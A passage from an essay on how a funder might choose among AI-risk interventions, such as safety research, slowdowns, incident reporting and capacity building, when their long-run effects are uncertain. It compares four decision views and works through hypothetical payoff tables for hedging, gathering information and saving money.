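Governments can also neglect or redirect an institution once they have built it. The American counterpart of Britain's institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has a budget of about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In September, 22 political leaders asked United Nations members to explore creating an institution that would bring governments together when AI passes certain levels of capability. The leaders of the United States,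 China, Britain and France were not among them, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

| Intervention | How it could help | How it could harm |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | Finds faults before AI becomes too powerful to correct | Makes AI more profitable; trains people who may switch to capabilities work |
| Safety-minded company | Shows rivals that careful practices are affordable | Adds a competitor that needs revenue |
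| Agreed slowdown | Gives safety research and governments time to catch up | Helps secret projects and countries that don't take part |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Reveals faults while they are small | Gives companies a reason not to look; may inform attackers |
| Institutions that can respond later | Let governments act quickly on new evidence | May reassure people without protecting them; may serve whoever controls them |

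### What each view implies

The next table gives the advice that seems to follow most naturally from each of four views. The first is that unforeseeable effects cancel out, and the second is that the sign of most interventions is indeterminate. The third is that effects on lasting outcomes can settle the sign, and the fourth is that feedback can replace long forecasts.

| Intervention | First view | Second view | Third view | Fourth view |
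|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | Fund it if better control outweighs faster progress | No overall verdict; judge it by nearer goals | Fund work on AI takeover and secret loyalties | Fund it in short rounds and continue what works |
| Safety-minded company | Only if its example outweighs the added competition | No overall verdict; consider other uses of the money | Only if it makes a lasting disaster less likely | Avoid it unless the founders could undo most of its effects |
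| Agreed slowdown | Support it if enough leading developers would join | No overall verdict | Support it if it covers the most dangerous projects | Begin with short waits that governments can extend |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Support it, since the costs look small | No overall verdict; honesty counts in its favor | Support it, above all for losses of control | Give it priority, because corrections need measurements |
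| Institutions that can respond later | Support them if they are likely to stay independent | No overall verdict; public accountability counts in their favor | Support them, with firm limits on their power | Give them priority, because someone has to make the corrections |

The entries for the first view depend on ordinary estimates, which people can dispute. Suppose the foundation thinks a new company's example would reduce the risk of disaster by 0.4 percentage points, but the extra competition would raise it by 0.6. It should keep its money, however many unforeseeable effects the company might have. If the two figures were reversed, it should start the company.

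On the second view, any single estimate of either figure that covers the whole future is arbitrary, so the choice has to rest on nearer goals and other values. A funder could support incident reporting because the public has a right to know what companies have found, without claiming to know its effect on the next million years. DiGiovanni points out in *Cluelessness* that people who reject his argument still have to decide where it goes wrong, because their choice of intervention depends on the answer. If we may set aside effects we are clueless about, near-term causes look best. If we should always form a best guess, we have to include as many strange and distant considerations as we can, which many funders don't do. If only cautious steps remain justified, we should save resources until the situation is clearer.

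The case for a slowdown is strongest under the third view, because extra time before a lasting state begins is worth far more than extra time afterwards. But this view is also a reason for caution about institutions, because an agency that can block any AI model in the world would be very useful to a government that wanted permanent power. The agency's founders would need to limit its powers and how long they last.

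For someone who holds the fourth view, the interventions depend on each other. Reports help little unless an institution can act on them, and the institution needs the reports to make informed decisions. Short waits fit well with both. Amodei's waiting period would give human researchers time to study a new model before it helps build its successor, and the responsible agency could extend the wait if they found something alarming.

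### Hedging between two guesses

Many of these disagreements are about whether faster AI progress would be good or bad. A funder who can't decide might pay for some projects that speed it up and some that slow it down. In the following hypothetical case, a foundation is choosing between intervention A, a new company, and intervention B, a campaign for a slowdown. Either would use the foundation's whole budget.

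| Choice | Value if faster progress is good | Value if faster progress is bad | Expected value if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | +4 | −2 | +1 |
| All on B | −2 | +4 | +1 |
| Half on each | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Find out first, then choose | +4 | +4 | +4 |

If faster progress is good, half of A is worth +2 and half of B is worth −1, for a total of +1. The total is also +1 if faster progress is bad, because the two values swap. The split doesn't have to be even, since the result is positive in both cases as long as A gets between one third and two thirds of the budget.

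Hedging does not raise the expected value here. A funder who holds the first view and thinks the two cases equally likely has no reason to prefer it to A or B alone, unless they dislike risk. It is more useful to someone who can't name a probability. Suppose the chance that faster progress is good could be anything from 10% to 90%. A and B are then each worth between −1.4 and +3.4, while half of each is worth +1 at every probability in that range. The maximality rule therefore ranks the hedge above doing nothing, though not above A or B. The hedge works for much the same reason as the coin flip in Thornley's essay.

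The calculation assumes that half the money buys half of each effect, but a frontier company with half the funding may achieve very little. If half the money bought only a quarter of each benefit and still caused half of each harm, the hedge would be worth 1 − 1 = 0. The two projects could also interfere with each other. A company that lobbied for permission to train bigger models would weaken the campaign for a slowdown, and journalists would be eager to report that the same foundation paid for both.

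A bigger problem is an effect that the foundation has left off its list. Suppose the company and the campaign would each convince a government that AI will decide the next war, and the government would then start a secret program. If this reduces the value of the outcome by 3 whether the foundation funds A, B or a mixture, the hedge is worth −2 in both cases. Splitting the money gives no protection, because the two projects cause the same harm. Adding a third project would help only if it made secret programs less likely, and the foundation couldn't look for such a project without having thought of the problem.

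The overlooked effect might also be good. If it could be worth anything from −3 to +3, the hedge is worth between −2 and +4. A funder who holds the first view would assume that the good and bad possibilities cancel, and would still value the hedge at +1. On the second view, we can't assume that they cancel. The hedge has a small margin of safety, because it is worse than doing nothing only if the overlooked harm exceeds 1.

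### What it is worth to find out first

If the foundation could learn whether faster progress is good before it chose, it would always pick the better intervention and get +4. That is 3 more than it can expect from any choice now, so the answer is worth up to 3.

The answer is worth less if the foundation already has a fairly confident opinion. A foundation that gives faster progress a 90% chance of being good expects 3.4 from A, so a perfect answer would add only 0.6. The answer is also worth less if it might be wrong. Research that points to the right intervention 80% of the time gives an expected value of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, a gain of 1.8 if the two cases started out equally likely, but research that is right only half the time adds nothing.

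The interventions can also lose effect while the foundation studies the question. If both lose half, even a perfect answer brings the total only to +2. If they lose three quarters, the foundation gains nothing by waiting. This is one reason to prefer studies with quick results, such as a trial of incident reporting in a single country, to a broad inquiry into whether AI is good for the world.

Information is also worth more than hedging when the secret program is counted. An informed choice would still be worth 4 − 3, or +1, although the foundation would never have learned about the harm. But no study done this decade can show whether faster progress would be good for the next million years. The calculation is most useful to funders whose two cases differ in something they can observe in time, such as whether safety techniques keep working as models improve.

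### Keeping money and talent for later

Capacity building means acquiring money, knowledge and talent for later use. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, once wrote that whenever he investigated the long-term benefits of an AI-related intervention, he concluded that it was nearly as likely to do harm as good. Almost all of his funding therefore went to things like producing new knowledge and training future experts.

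In an online discussion, a safety researcher argued that this sort of pessimism goes too far. Suppose two equally skilled teams have an hour with the rulebook of a complicated new board game. One team studies the rules and plans, while the other throws the rulebook away and watches television. Most of us would bet on the first team, even though it has no feedback and might talk itself into a terrible strategy.

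This is a good reply to anyone who thinks planning is useless, but it is less convincing about planning that other people can use. The players' notes don't help the other team, and their studying doesn't change the rules. But research on AI safety may help someone build a more powerful system, and people who receive training choose their own employers. The researcher accepted that some safety publications could do harm, and proposed checking each project for specific dangers. For example, studying what would happen if a cosmic ray flipped a bit in an AI's computer is clearly useful and wouldn't obviously harm anyone. He also suspected that governance projects were more often ambiguous than technical ones, and the grantmaker worked mostly on governance. The reader who disagreed with him said that learning about such accidents had been useful, but had also made almost every other intervention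 harder to judge.

DiGiovanni distinguishes high-footprint from low-footprint capacity building. Building a movement or gaining influence over AI companies has a high footprint, and the history of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic shows how people can use such capacity in ways its builders did not intend. Saving money, or doing research and sharing it selectively, has a low footprint. His objection to Vinding, that we understand the side effects only coarsely, applies to both kinds. In his replies to critics, he adds that the side effects may well include large effects on lasting outcomes, so capacity building faces the same problem as direct attempts to influence those outcomes. Even saving money could do harm if other funders copied the saver and missed a moment when money would have helped, or if the saver later spent the money on something harmful.

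One of his critics replied that unawareness should count in favor of capacity, since much of the value of capacity lies in letting people act on considerations nobody has thought of yet. A participant in the *cluelessness critiques week discussion thread* made the related point that if we could in principle learn to compare some strategies, we should at least sometimes be justified in taking the steps needed to learn this. It does seem absurd to be unable to say whether learning is worthwhile. DiGiovanni can grant that capacity has this advantage and still deny that we know how the advantage compares with the side effects.

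The invented case shows what would decide the matter. Suppose the foundation saves its budget until somebody discovers whether faster progress is good, and then spends it on the right intervention. There is a 50% chance that the race ends first and the money achieves nothing. There is also some chance, m, that whoever controls the money by then spends it on the wrong intervention. Saving is worth

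0.5 × (4 − 6m)

This beats hedging now if m is 20%, when it comes to 1.4, but not if m is 40%, when it comes to 0.8. A funder who can only place m between 10% and 60% gets a range of 0.2 to 1.7, so they know it is better than doing nothing but can't tell whether it beats the hedge. The foundation can reduce m by choosing trustees carefully and writing down what the money is for, though instructions written now may seem unwise in ten years.

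### Turning to near-term good

Another response to doubts about the long run is to help people in ways that we can check, which can include work on AI. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and his government's budget includes another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defenses, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A foundation could pay for similar defenses in poorer countries and find out within a year or two whether hospitals there stayed open.

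There are two quite different arguments for doing so. The first is that distant effects may wash out in expectation, which is the worry Tarsney set out to test. Suppose the distant effects of any $1 million grant are worth between −10 and +10 lives in expectation, while the same grant to health programs saves 333 lives, as in his example. The health programs are then clearly better than a campaign that does nothing in the near term.

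The second argument begins from indeterminacy and requires a further assumption. If the distant effects of each grant could be worth anything from −2,000 to +4,000 lives, adding 333 lives to one grant doesn't make it the better one. To prefer the health programs, a funder has to set the distant effects aside, which means accepting some form of bracketing. DiGiovanni has some sympathy for this but doubts that the resulting reason is as strong as it would be if the distant effects canceled out. On a smaller scale, he thinks he may be clueless about how his choices affect his loved ones over their whole lives, but if he could spare one of them some pointless pain now, that would still feel like a weighty reason to act.

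Grouping the effects is still difficult. DiGiovanni suggests dividing people's lives into moments and looking at who gains and who loses. Some moments of suffering in the far future will exist only if a malaria donation backfires, so the donation is definitely bad for those. Other moments will exist only if it goes well. Setting aside the unclear cases leaves one group of moments that counts in favor of donating and another that counts against it.

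Near-term effects can conflict too. Faster economic growth makes people richer within a few years, but it also leads them to eat more meat, so more farm animals suffer. Someone who gives animals a lot of weight could be unsure whether growth does more good than harm even over those few years. Still, people can count hospital closures and farm animals, and check their predictions the next year. The main drawback of focusing on near-term good is that it may leave the largest dangers to others. A funder who holds the third view would think this focus a mistake if even one affordable project clearly reduced the chance of extinction.

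### Choices that stay the same

On DiGiovanni's version of the second view, impartial reasons don't favor any act over any other. So all four views can support the same choice only if, on his version, nearer goals or values such as honesty give a reason for it.

A well-designed duty to report incidents comes closest to passing this test. It costs little, warns of losses of control, provides the feedback that later corrections need, and keeps the public honestly informed. Companies could give a regulator confidential access to details that might help attackers and publish the rest. An independent body could investigate serious cases, and the law could punish companies more severely for hiding a fault than for having one. The Manchester Compact would be worth supporting for this part alone if governments made its second guardrail a real obligation.

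Unless the foundation has specific evidence about how rivals would respond, none of the four views supports starting another frontier company. Without that evidence, the first and third views don't show that the company would do more good than harm, the second gives no impartial reason to start it, and the fourth counts against it because it would be so hard to undo. This doesn't prove that the company would do harm, but it would cost a great deal, and the same money could buy hospital defenses or safety research that the foundation could stop funding after a year.

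All four views also allow the foundation to ignore incidental details of timing, such as which week it sends a grant, unless it has reason to think the week matters. None of them gives it a reason to break promises or mislead the public for a speculative gain in the far future.

Keeping options open is nearly as widely acceptable, but someone who holds the third view will want a few commitments to be hard to reverse. According to The Korea Times, the United States and China agreed in November 2024 that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be delegated to AI. A funder who valued only flexibility might want to review that promise every few years, while one who worried about extinction would rather make it permanent.
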